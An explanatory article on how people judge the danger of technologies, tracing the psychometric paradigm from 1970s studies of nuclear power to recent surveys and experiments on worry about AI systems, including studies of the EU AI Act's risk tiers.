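# How the public judges the danger of different AI systems

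## How do researchers measure what people find dangerous?

Risk perception is a person's judgment of how dangerous something is, rather than a measured or modelled estimate of the harm. Psychologists began to study it systematically in the 1970s, when the technologies in dispute were nuclear power, pesticides and food additives. Their questionnaires and statistical methods are now standard tools for studying opinions of newer technologies, including artificial intelligence. In this approach, called the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on the same scales, and researchers look for the features that go with high perceived risk.

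### Fear and death tolls

The field grew out of a mismatch between how much harm a technology causes and how dangerous it feels. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, point out that car crashes kill and injure many more people every year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. Fear of radiation cannot be the whole explanation. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, reported that nuclear power evoked more dread than almost any other technological activity, while people tended to underestimate the risks of diagnostic X-rays, which the psychologists considered similar to nuclear power.

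People get many death tolls wrong, but those errors don't fully explain how they judge risk. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that lay people's estimates of the yearly deaths from a hazard are somewhat like the technical estimates, but their ratings of its "risk" differ from their own death estimates. The group's earlier article *Rating the Risks* (1979) compared the risk ratings of three lay groups with the best available death figures for 25 activities and technologies. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.62, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. People were therefore considering something besides the number of deaths, which researchers then had to identify.

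An engineer, Chauncey Starr, had already tried to answer a related question without surveying anyone. He argued in 1969 that society reaches a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so statistics on existing activities reveal how much risk people accept. According to Slovic and colleagues, Starr concluded that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit (people accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit), and that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from things they choose, such as skiing, than from things others impose on them, such as food preservatives. The premise is the weak point, because people may put up with a risk they don't know about or can't refuse. When psychologists asked people directly, they said the current risk of most activities was too high, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society has already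 reached the balance it prefers.

### The rating method

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published the founding questionnaire study in 1978. Their 76 participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and some of the members' husbands. The questionnaire covered 30 hazards, from bicycles, food colouring and home appliances to handguns, surgery and nuclear power.

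Some participants judged only risk and others only benefit. Those judging risk considered the chance of dying from each item, ranked all 30, and gave the least risky a 10. They rated the others relative to that one, so a 20 meant twice as risky and a 200 meant twenty times as risky. Then all participants judged whether each activity's current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity should be. In 1978, half of the judgments were that an activity should be safer.

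The method became famous for the last part of the questionnaire, in which participants rated every hazard from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics that the researchers suspected mattered. The table shows the scales and the average ratings for three of the hazards, taken from Fox-Glassman and Weber's repeat of the study in 2013.

| Scale | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | X-rays | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
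| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.08 | 3.86 | 1.82 |
| Immediacy | immediate | delayed | 4.39 | 5.74 | 3.14 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.59 | 3.89 | 2.22 |
| Knowledge in science | known precisely | not known | 2.47 | 2.32 | 2.29 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.19 | 3.52 | 5.42 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.73 | 4.90 | 6.42 |
| Catastrophic potential | kills one at a time | kills many at once | 5.97 | 2.01 | 2.33 |
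| Dread | people think about it calmly | gut-level dread | 5.28 | 2.49 | 1.61 |
| Severity | a mishap is certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 3.19 | 3.42 |

The large gaps between respondents' ratings of nuclear power and X-rays were in catastrophic potential, dread and severity, which helps explain the puzzle about radiation. Respondents thought science understood the two about equally well, and they rated X-rays as slower to do harm.

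These figures are averages over all respondents. Averaging reduces each hazard to nine numbers and discards considerable disagreement between people. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, participants' rankings of perceived risk scored 0.50 in 1978 and 0.37 in 2013. The maps described below therefore show where a group places each hazard, and perhaps no single member would place it exactly there.

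Nine numbers per hazard are still too many to take in, and they overlap. Hazards that people call voluntary they also tend to call controllable and well known. Factor analysis exploits such overlaps. Suppose someone measured a few hundred people's height, arm length and shoe size. The three measurements would rise and fall together, and one underlying quantity, call it body size, would stand in for all of them with little loss. Factor analysis searches for quantities of this kind, called factors, and expresses each of the original scales in terms of them:

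rating on a scale ≈ (loading on factor 1 × score on factor 1) + (loading on factor 2 × score on factor 2)

with the ratings first put on a common footing. Each hazard has a score on each factor. Each scale has a loading, a number between −1 and 1 which measures how closely that scale follows the factor. The loadings also show how much of the variation between hazards a factor accounts for: square them, add the squares and divide by the number of scales. For the first factor in the 2013 data the squares add up to 4.23, and 4.23 divided by 9 is 0.47, or 47% of the variation.

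Factor analysis finds the factors, but the researcher chooses a name for each one by looking at which scales load heavily on it. A factor cannot emerge from a question that was not on the questionnaire.

### Dread and unknown risk

In 1978, Fischhoff and colleagues found that two factors accounted for 80% of the variation across the nine scales. The larger factor, which they called technological risk, accounted for 59% and combined risks that are involuntary, new, uncontrollable and poorly understood. The smaller, which they called severity, accounted for 21% and was based mostly on how likely a mishap is to kill, and partly on the dread and catastrophe scales. Later studies grouped the scales somewhat differently and named the factors dread and unknown risk. As most researchers now use the terms, dread is the cluster of ratings for hazards that feel frightening, uncontrollable, fatal and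 potentially catastrophic. Unknown risk is the cluster for hazards that are new, unobservable, delayed in effect or poorly understood by science. Lack of control was grouped with newness and poor understanding in 1978, but later studies grouped it with dread.

Slovic's article *Perception of risk* (1987), published in *Science*, made these two factors widely known by drawing them as a map. The map covers 81 hazards and 18 scales, with dread increasing from left to right and unknown risk from bottom to top. Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste lie towards the corner where both are high, and bicycles lie near the opposite corner. A hazard's position was related to what people wanted done about it, and dread mattered most. Slovic and colleagues found that the higher a hazard was on dread, the riskier lay people thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter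 the regulation they favoured. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

Although studies repeatedly produced similar maps, Slovic and colleagues concluded from other researchers' work that there is "no universal cognitive map". Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people directly how similar pairs of hazards were, without giving them a list of characteristics, and got a different arrangement. People put homicide close to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the standard scales are quite different from theirs. Another pair of researchers analysed individuals instead of averages and found four types of respondent, including people who saw whatever was beneficial as safe and people who saw some activities as both very beneficial and very risky. This limits how well the standard scales can capture fears about AI, because someone who thinks of a chatbot as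 a kind of search engine and someone who thinks of it as a kind of person may rate it alike on control and newness but be afraid of different things.

### The same questions in 2013

Researchers had already used the method with students, experts and people in countries such as Norway, Hungary and Korea, but few had studied whether judgments of everyday hazards change over the decades. Fox-Glassman and Weber reused the 30 hazards and kept as close to the original wording as they could. In August 2013 they recruited 83 people across the United States through Amazon's online labour market, then dropped eight who clearly had not read the instructions. Of the 75 who remained, 33 judged risks and 42 judged benefits.

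The order of the hazards hardly changed between 1978 and 2013. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for perceived benefit. Participants rated handguns, nuclear power and smoking among the riskiest items, and food colouring and home appliances among the safest. Perceived risk and perceived benefit were again unrelated across the list.

The two factors also reappeared, but unknown risk now accounted for 47% of the variation, down from 59%, and dread for 37%, up from 21%. More of the scales also loaded strongly on dread. The loading for control went from −0.24 in 1978 to −0.88, and the loading for involuntariness went from 0.03 to 0.65. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that public and scientific knowledge of these technologies has grown, which would weaken the unknown factor, and that round-the-clock news may have strengthened dread. The age of the list may also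 have contributed to the shift, which fits the first half of their explanation. Nothing on it was new in 2013, and respondents rated the 30 items as markedly older and better understood than the 1978 group had. Unknown risk might account for more of the variation if the list included recent inventions.

Changes in how people rated individual hazards sometimes matched changes in the actual risk. Dread of commercial aviation fell over decades in which crashes and deaths declined. Nuclear power, an outlier on both dread and unknown risk in 1978, dropped to tenth of 30 hazards on unknown risk, though people still dreaded it. Ratings of vaccinations rose on both factors, even though vaccinations became safer and more effective.

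In the 2013 data, a one-unit rise on the dread factor added about 4.4 points to perceived risk, while a one-unit rise on the unknown factor subtracted about 4.5. So being unknown does not by itself make a hazard seem riskier, at least on a list like this one, contrary to the usual summary of the theory that people fear what is dreadful and what is unknown. This is because the top of the ranking includes familiar things that everybody knows can kill, such as handguns, smoking, fire fighting, police work and motor vehicles. The risk question was also about dying, which favours hazards with a record of deaths.

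In 1978, people wanted the largest risk reductions for the hazards they thought riskiest, and in 2013 that link had vanished. This finding deserves less trust because the averages behind it are odd. Respondents apparently wanted skiing to become some 7 to 12 times safer but were content with smoking and handguns more or less as they are. More generally, Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that neither study had a large enough sample to compare the two sets of factors statistically, and that the populations differed. The growth of dread is therefore a plausible reading of two small samples, but it is less certain than the stable ranking.

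### A thousand hazards

Thirty hazards is also a small set, and the researchers chose it themselves. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) used a much larger dataset, the Basel Risk Norms, which covers 1,004 sources of risk. They started from 10,351 nouns and verbs and kept those that human voters, assisted by software that measures similarity of meaning, judged to be plausible risks. In one online sample, 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 items were, on a scale from −100 to 100. In another sample, 2,360 people each rated 20 items on the nine familiar scales.

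With so many hazards, the division into dread and unknown risk is less clear. Two factors still captured almost 80% of the variation, but the first accounted for nearly all of that, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first looks like dread, and it correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second does not look much like unknown risk, because some of the scales that should define it, such as newness and whether those exposed know the risk, followed the first factor at least as closely. Hussain and colleagues infer that the division may oversimplify, and their evidence is stronger than the small studies' evidence for it. This casts less doubt on the nine scales themselves, which together predicted 81.8% of the variation in perceived risk among hazards not used to fit the model. The next section covers how much of this carries over to AI.

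Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 items. Hussain and colleagues mention it repeatedly as an example, alongside vaccination and nuclear energy, but do not discuss where it falls on the scales. Its position would also be dated, because they finished collecting data on October 10, 2022, shortly before the public launch of ChatGPT, when most respondents could have had little experience of talking to an AI system. The items were single words or two-word phrases without explanation, so each respondent had to decide what "artificial intelligence" meant, and could have thought of a spam filter or a robot soldier.

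### Calibration

None of this settles whether people worry about the right things. The scales describe what goes with worry, and for the further question one needs a notion of calibration, which here means how well worry matches danger. (Psychologists also use the word for the match between confidence and accuracy. In that sense people are often badly calibrated: when participants put the odds that they were right at 100 to 1, Slovic and colleagues report, they were right 73% of the time.)

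Calibration covers both a person's overall level of worry and the order in which they rank the hazards, and a person can get one right and the other completely wrong. Suppose someone has measured the danger of three imaginary AI systems, and a person's worry about each, on the same scale from 0 to 10.

| System | Danger | Anna's worry | Ben's worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Customer-service chatbot | 3 | 5 | 3 |
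| Power-grid controller | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 4 |

A survey that reports only average worry can make the worse judge of danger look like the better one. Suppose Anna ranks AI systems correctly by danger but rates each one two points too high. Ben's average rating is exactly right, but he worries too much about the spam filter and too little about more dangerous systems. He would look more accurate in the survey, even though he would spend a safety budget on the wrong systems, while Anna would only spend too much.

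In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) gave 111 students and 77 League of Women Voters members 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death. They asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans, and how many times more. Participants could generally identify the more common cause when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but there were striking exceptions. For example, only 20% of the students chose strokes over accidents, although strokes caused 85% more deaths than all accidents combined. When participants estimated yearly deaths, they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, so the errors partly offset each other in any overall average. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed many of the mistakes to how easily an event comes to mind, since tornadoes, for instance, are easier to recall than asthma deaths.

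The size of people's risk estimates also changes easily with the information they are given and the way the question is worded. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which two groups estimated the number of deaths from various causes. One group was first told, accurately, that about 50,000 Americans a year died in motor vehicle accidents, and the other that about 1,000 died by electrocution. The group given the smaller number made lower estimates for most causes, in some cases by a factor of five. In another study, people put the death rate from influenza at 393 per 100,000 cases when asked for the rate directly. When people were told how many catch it and asked how many die, the answers implied a rate of 6 per 100,000.

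Most polls can't show whether the public worries too much or too little about AI, because they don't measure worry in a unit that can be compared with danger, such as deaths per year or the probability of some event. An answer of "very concerned" can't be converted into a number of deaths. Checking whether people rank AI systems in the right order takes less information, since it only requires knowing which of two systems is more dangerous and which one people fear more.

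Researchers still need an estimate of the actual danger to compare with people's judgments. For causes of death, Lichtenstein and colleagues could use public health statistics. Slovic and colleagues observed that the risks of technologies too new to have a long record of accidents, such as nuclear power and recombinant DNA, have to be estimated through theoretical analysis that relies heavily on judgment. For AI, the estimates come largely from expert threat models, in which specialists describe what harms AI could cause, how they could happen, and how likely and severe they are.

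## Do dread, novelty and lack of control explain worry about AI?

The classic questionnaires covered hazards such as bicycles, pesticides and reactors, so the features associated with high perceived risk there may not explain worry about AI. Research on AI is growing quickly. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) covers 64 studies of narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Most of these studies come from Asia and North America and concern health, consumer behaviour and finance. The factors that recur include familiarity, trust and privacy. Of these three, only familiarity corresponds to one of the nine classic scales.

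The review also found a lack of systematic research on how people form these perceptions. Surveys typically record people's worry and their other beliefs at a single point in time. Dread or novelty could plausibly raise worry about AI, but studies showing that they do are hard to find.

### Dread and catastrophic potential

A hazard that might kill many people at once leaves no chance to learn from small accidents first, and even thinking about it is upsetting. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, adds that once the probability passes a fairly low threshold, people care more about how bad the consequences would be than how likely they are. If this holds for AI, a disaster that people think is merely possible could worry them almost as much as one they think is likely.

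The closest test of dread is *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 300 Italian workers, 156 of them in IT jobs, about seven digital hazards in April 2025. Participants first rated how risky each hazard was, from 1 to 7, and then rated it on nine scales much like the classic ones. The dread score was the average of five scales, which covered how uncontrollable, terrifying, fatal and involuntary the hazard is, and how many people face it. The other four scales made up an unknown-risk score, which covered how new the hazard is, how delayed its effects are, and how little workers and experts know about it.

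| Hazard | Riskiness | Dread | Unknown risk | Correlation of riskiness with dread | Correlation of riskiness with unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 | 0.40 | −0.07 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 | 0.32 | −0.17 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| Sharing on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
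| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 | 0.47 | −0.05 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Participants who dreaded a hazard more than others did also tended to rate it as riskier. This correlation held for all seven hazards and was strongest for generative AI. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two ratings have in common, so dread accounts for about 22% of the differences between participants in how risky they thought generative AI was.

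Even so, generative AI ranked as the second least risky item. The choice of items probably explains much of this. The four items ranked riskiest were all crimes or tools for committing them, and the descriptions that participants read made that clear. For generative AI, participants read only that it produces images, texts and videos, with ChatGPT and similar products as examples. Ranking generative AI below crimes is poor evidence that Italian workers are relaxed about AI.

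The study provides little evidence about catastrophe. It replaced the classic question about whether a risk kills many people at once with one about how many people face the risk. Carbone and colleagues also report correlations only for the overall dread score, not for its five scales, so their results support dread as a combined measure.

### Novelty and familiarity

The Italian participants who found generative AI more unknown did not find it riskier, as the correlation was close to zero (−0.05). Novelty might be expected to make a hazard seem riskier, because a new hazard has no track record to show how bad it might get and people have had no practice in avoiding it. Participants did see generative AI as unfamiliar. Carbone and colleagues sorted them into four groups by their patterns of ratings, and every group rated it the least known of the seven hazards, even a group made up mostly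 of IT staff, who rated their own cybersecurity expertise highly. The groups overlap heavily, so the exact boundaries between them matter little.

This agrees with Fox-Glassman and Weber's results for everyday hazards, where unknown risk was, if anything, associated with lower perceived risk. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), Sjöberg also concluded from several decades of work that novelty matters little.

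Two other studies of generative AI seem to point the other way. *Between AI fear and digital agency*, a survey experiment with 1,800 people, examined the technology's power to blur the line between real and synthetic. Tech-savvy people and heavier social media users saw less risk in it, and unfamiliarity was associated with more fear. *Who fears Generative Artificial Intelligence?*, which developed a questionnaire about such fears with 303 participants, also reports less fear among people who used the technology more and knew it better.

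The findings are compatible if one separates the newness of a technology from a person's inexperience with it. A programmer who uses a chatbot all day and a pensioner who has never opened one can agree that the technology is new and that scientists understand it poorly. But they differ in experience, and fear may depend on that instead. Fear may also cause the inexperience, since people who find AI frightening have a good reason not to use it. Settling the question would require an experiment that randomly assigned some people to use AI for several months and then compared their worry with everyone else's.

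### Control over one's own risk

Controllability covers both how far people think they can prevent or limit the harm themselves and how far they think anyone can. These two beliefs could affect worry differently. Someone who feels able to avoid a danger can regard it as other people's problem, while someone who thinks nobody can stop it doesn't have that reassurance.

Sjöberg describes a 1999 survey of the Swedish population in which respondents rated the risks of information technology, such as computer viruses and credit card fraud, as clearly larger for other people than for themselves. This gap is normal for smoking and drinking, which people believe they control, but it had been unusual for technologies. People see nearly the same risk to themselves as to others from nuclear power, for instance. Sjöberg inferred that people thought, rightly or wrongly, that they could protect themselves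 from the hazards of computing.

How far this applies to AI surely depends on how the AI is used. People can choose not to open a suspicious attachment or talk to a chatbot, but they can't opt out of having an algorithm assess their bail application.

In the Swedish work, people seem to answer about the risk to others when a question does not specify who is at risk. But for technologies over which they feel little control, their demand for regulation follows the risk to themselves more closely. A survey that asks only how risky AI is may therefore miss the worry that drives people's views on policy.

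### Control over government

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested the wider sense of control in an experiment in the United Kingdom, with 1,198 people in the final analysis. Each person read three short descriptions of how government handles a task: one about taxes, one about welfare benefits and one about the risk assessments used in bail decisions. Chance determined which of five versions of each description they saw:

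- Human officials do the work, as they do now.
- AI does routine work and brings benefits such as greater efficiency.
- AI brings the same benefits, but government comes to depend on it and loses its own expertise.
- AI brings the same benefits, but people may be unable to challenge its decisions fully.
- AI brings the same benefits, but nobody can easily see how it reaches its decisions.

After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their agreement with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". They also said whether the state should use more AI, less, or about as much as now.

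Average trust was 3.21 in the version with human officials and 3.71 in the version that mentioned only AI's benefits. The feeling of lost control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Adding any one of the drawbacks raised that feeling to around 5.4 and lowered trust below its level for human officials. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of the people who read about a drawback wanted less AI in government.

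Because people were randomly assigned the descriptions they read, the descriptions must have caused these differences, whereas the correlations from Italy cannot establish cause. But the experiment measured feelings of control as an outcome, so it shows that AI in government makes people feel less in control, not whether feeling less in control makes them worry about AI. The wish for less AI rose as people felt less in control, but their trust also fell, and either change could have been responsible.

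Part of the jump to 5.4 may only show that respondents understood what they read, because a paragraph explaining that people cannot challenge a decision all but states that control has been lost. The smaller rise after the purely favourable description is more informative. But Wuttke and colleagues had no version that described AI doing the work without mentioning any benefits, so they cannot separate the effect of AI's involvement from the effect of hearing that it is efficient.

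Control, which had already moved from one classic factor to the other, may not always belong with either. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined how Americans perceived COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Fear, fatality and catastrophe grouped together for all four, but for two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. If AI resembles those two, the Italian dread score combines perceptions that should be measured separately, and its correlation of 0.47 with riskiness might come mostly from fear or mostly from a sense of helplessness.

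### Benefit

People who see more benefit in a technology usually also see less risk, even though someone can accept a risk for its benefits without thinking the technology safe, as a motorcyclist might. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024) describes this pattern as consistent across fields that include gene technology and nuclear energy. AI fits the pattern. Gabbiadini and colleagues (2024) found that the social value and the social risk people see in AI are opposed to each other. PsyPost reports that in German ratings of 71 AI scenarios, perceived benefit predicted the overall value people placed on AI much better than perceived risk did.

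Sjöberg suggests that it also matters whether people think they could manage without the technology. In December 1864, a few weeks after the railway between Stockholm and Malmö opened, a freight train hit a passenger train at Sandsjö station and killed seven people. The newspapers covered it for months, yet there was no call to give up railways. After the accidents at Harrisburg and Chernobyl, by contrast, many Swedes wanted to phase out nuclear power. Sjöberg's explanation is that the railway had no substitute, while people believed there were other ways to make electricity.

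Swedish respondents in Sjöberg's surveys also thought information technology was hard to replace. By the same logic, people should oppose AI less in uses where they feel they can't do without it. This is a guess based on older technologies, and one accident in 1864 is weak evidence for it. Researchers could test it cheaply by adding a question about substitutes to their surveys.

### Trust

Hardly anyone can inspect an AI system, so most people have to judge it partly by whether they trust the companies that build it and the agencies that supervise it. Trust is therefore one of the recurring factors in the review of narrow AI, but its importance may be easy to exaggerate. For other hazards, Sjöberg found that trust commonly explains only about 10% of the variation in perceived risk. One study found a much stronger link, but it measured trust and risk with similar attitude statements, and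 people tend to give similar answers to similar questions, whatever the topic.

In Sjöberg's data, distrust of experts and organisations mattered less than the belief that science does not have all the answers. Some Swedes who voted against a nuclear waste site did not especially distrust the industry or the authorities. Similarly, someone might think AI developers are honest but doubt that they understand what they have built. Better supervision of the companies would do little to reassure such a person. The experiment on AI in government measured how AI changes trust in government, so it cannot show how distrust affects worry about AI.

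### One feeling behind many ratings

People see less risk where they see more benefit. This is odd, because few people keep things that are both dangerous and useless, so one might expect riskier things to have greater benefits. The usual explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people consult a general good or bad feeling about something instead of assessing its features one by one. A good feeling leads them to judge the benefits high and the risks low, and a bad feeling does the reverse.

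The shortcut may also help explain why perceived risk and benefit were unrelated in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study. Different people judged each, so no one person's feeling could influence both judgements.

The affect heuristic, people's tendency to judge something by their overall feeling about it, makes it hard to learn which feature of AI causes worry. An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators and come to loathe AI may well call it frightening, uncontrollable, useless and run by people she doesn't trust. A colleague who enjoys the same tools may say the reverse on every point. In a survey full of such people, each feature will correlate with worry even if none of them caused it. Statistical adjustment does little to solve this problem when the ratings all reflect the same feeling.

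There are signs that this happens with AI. *Who fears Generative Artificial Intelligence?* found that fears of lost jobs, social inequality, lost autonomy and other harms formed a single dimension, and that a negative attitude to AI was among the best predictors of fear. Using the Basel Risk Norms, Hussain and colleagues supplemented the nine classic scales with a model built from the words people freely associate with each hazard. This raised the share of variation explained by about nine percentage points, to 91.0%. They also found that models built from language and word associations capture emotional aspects of risk perception that the classic scales leave out.

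This problem especially affects dread. Sjöberg argues that dread is probably a consequence of perceived risk rather than a cause, and that the researchers who developed the classic model mistook correlation for causation. A person who has already concluded that AI is dangerous will naturally dread it, so the Italian correlation of 0.47 can't establish which came first.

In the British experiment, a favourable description of AI made people trust government more but feel less in control of it. This is some evidence that feeling alone doesn't explain their judgments, because a description that worked only by creating good feeling should have increased both trust and the sense of control. At least in this setting, then, people can think well of what AI does and still notice that it reduces their control.

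### Averages and individuals

Sjöberg's best-known objection is that most of the classic studies averaged ratings across people. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996), Sjöberg called the resulting explanatory power a "statistical illusion". *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) reports that the classic model explains only around 20% of the variation in individual ratings.

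An invented example shows how the gap arises. Four people rate three AI systems from 0 to 10, first for dread and then for worry.

| System | Carla: dread, worry | David: dread, worry | Emma: dread, worry | Frank: dread, worry | Average: dread, worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | 5, 5 | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Customer-service chatbot | 7, 7 | 7, 3 | 3, 7 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Power-grid controller | 9, 9 | 9, 5 | 5, 9 | 5, 5 | 7, 7 |

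In the last column, average dread and average worry rise together with a correlation of 1, so dread appears to explain 100% of the variation in worry. A correlation is the covariance of two ratings (how far they vary together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. For the twelve individual pairs, the covariance is 2.67 and both ratings have a variance of 6.67, so the correlation is only 2.67 / 6.67 = 0.40. Squaring this gives 0.16, so dread explains only 16% of the variation in worry. The same answers give different results because averaging removed the differences between people, which made up most of the variation.

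The Italian data show a similar pattern. Average dread and average riskiness correlate at about 0.75 across the seven hazards, while among the participants rating any one hazard the correlation ranges from 0.26 to 0.47. The first correlation rests on only seven points, but the drop is the kind Sjöberg describes, and the 22% for generative AI is close to Sjöberg's 20%.

Defenders of the classic approach reply that this comparison changes two things at once. It replaces averages with individual ratings, and it asks why some people worry more than others instead of why some hazards seem riskier than others. The invented example shows why the change of question matters. Each of the four people worries more about the systems they dread more, so dread perfectly predicts which system each person worries about most. But dread doesn't predict who worries most about a single system, such as the spam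 filter. David dreads it but doesn't worry about it, while Emma worries about it without dreading it.

Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, used ratings from Santiago, Chile, to separate the effect of no longer averaging ratings from the effect of trying to explain differences between people. Both changes reduced how much the classic features explained, by about the same amount. So Sjöberg was right that averaging makes the model look better, but some of its weak performance with individuals arises because it was not designed to explain differences between people. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports that two factors, catastrophic potential and social and personal exposure, may account for differences among participants as well.

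Cultural theory, an alternative explanation that traces people's fears to their social worldviews, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in individual worry, according to Sjöberg. Demographics do little better for AI. In a survey by Clearer Thinking, a regression explained just 8% of the variation in concern, and only spirituality and being a woman noticeably predicted it.

Sjöberg proposes adding a question about whether a technology is unnatural or tampers with nature, which considerably improved the classic model for other hazards. Sjöberg's second proposal is to explain perceived risk by people's attitude to the technology, their general sensitivity to risk and their view of the specific risk. In a Swedish study of nuclear waste, these three factors together explained well over 60% of perceived risk. But a person's attitude to nuclear technology is close to their opinion of its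 dangers, so this result may reflect little more than the affect heuristic.

### What carries over to AI

Studies of AI directly link dread to worry, but they measure dread as a combination of several scales, and the link is a correlation in which either could cause the other. The evidence for inexperience with AI is of the same kind. The newness of the technology has been tested less often, and the Italian ratings are evidence against it. Higher perceived benefit clearly goes with lower perceived risk, but the affect heuristic could produce that pattern even if perceived benefit had no effect of its own. Trust comes up repeatedly in studies of AI, while the doubts about how much it matters come from research on nuclear waste and other older hazards.

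Control has the best evidence in one respect, because an experiment by Wuttke and colleagues found that AI made people feel they had lost some of it. The evidence that losing control increases worry still comes from research on other hazards, as does all the evidence on catastrophic potential. The lack of AI-specific evidence on catastrophic potential is an important gap because the gravest fears about AI are of catastrophe.

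## Do people worry more about some AI systems than others?

Surveys often ask about AI in general, or about a broad category such as generative AI. But AI includes both programs that recommend films and programs that help judges choose prison sentences, and a mistake by a sentencing program could keep someone in prison years too long. If people's worry matched the danger, they would worry far more about the sentencing program.

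Researchers disagree about whether people worry more about some AI systems than others. One study of 48 systems found that people see them all as moderately risky. Studies of AI in different occupations, and of robots and cars, found clearer differences. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the researchers asked. People consistently rank at least some AI systems in the same order, but the gaps between systems are small when researchers name each one in a single line, and can be large when they explain what could go wrong.

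### Forty-eight systems and three legal tiers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety, fundamental rights and values such as democracy. It bans a short list of uses because no safeguard could make their risk acceptable. It permits high-risk uses if developers meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Most other systems count as minimal risk, and their developers may follow the same requirements voluntarily.

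Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, tested whether the public sees the same three levels. They analysed answers from 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. Team members with legal training sorted a long list of possible systems into the three levels, and the team dropped any that didn't clearly fit one. That left 12 minimal-risk systems, 26 high-risk ones and 10 prohibited ones.

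Participants first read the Act's definitions of "AI system" and "risk" and answered a comprehension question about each. Each person then saw four of the 48 systems, chosen at random, one at a time. One sentence described each system, for example as one that grades students' written exams. Participants rated how much risk the system posed to 13 things, from 0 (no risk at all) through 3 (moderate risk) to 6 (extreme risk). Ten of these were rights, such as health, data protection, equal treatment and a fair trial. The other three were democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Finally, participants said whether the system should be banned, regulated in some way or left unregulated. Each system received about 118 assessments.

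Average ratings across all 48 systems ranged from 2.57 (risk to the environment) to 3.76 (risk to personal data). Lima and colleagues suggest that people who agreed with the Act would have rated prohibited systems at around 6, high-risk systems between 3 and 5, and minimal-risk systems between 0 and 2. The actual gaps between tiers were far smaller. The table shows how many points higher the stricter tier scored on six of the 13 risks and on the average of all 13.

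| Risk to | High-risk above minimal | Prohibited above high-risk | Prohibited above minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Equal treatment | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Fair trial | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Democracy | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Health | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.31 |
| Intellectual property | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

Participants rated minimal-risk systems reliably lower than high-risk systems on nine of the 13 risks, and lower than prohibited systems on every risk except the one to intellectual property. But prohibited and high-risk systems differed reliably only on the risks to liberty, freedom of expression and democracy. Even the largest gap in the study, for liberty, was about two-thirds of a point on a scale spanning six points.

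Opinions on regulation were just as flat. The shares below follow from the regression estimates that Lima and colleagues report.

| Tier | Example | Ban | Regulate in some way | Leave unregulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | recommending music | 8.5% | 80.9% | 10.6% |
| High risk | deciding which employees to dismiss | 13.6% | 80.2% | 6.2% |
| Prohibited | inferring students' emotions in class | 17.6% | 77.0% | 5.4% |

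Fewer than one person in five wanted to ban the systems that the EU has banned, but nearly nine in ten wanted even systems such as music recommenders to be regulated or banned. The middle answer, "regulated in some way", was easy to choose because it could mean anything from a warning label to a strict licence. By the regression estimates, someone who rated all 13 risks one point higher was only about seven percentage points more likely to want a ban, and even someone who rated every risk as extreme would have had only about a one in three chance of wanting one.

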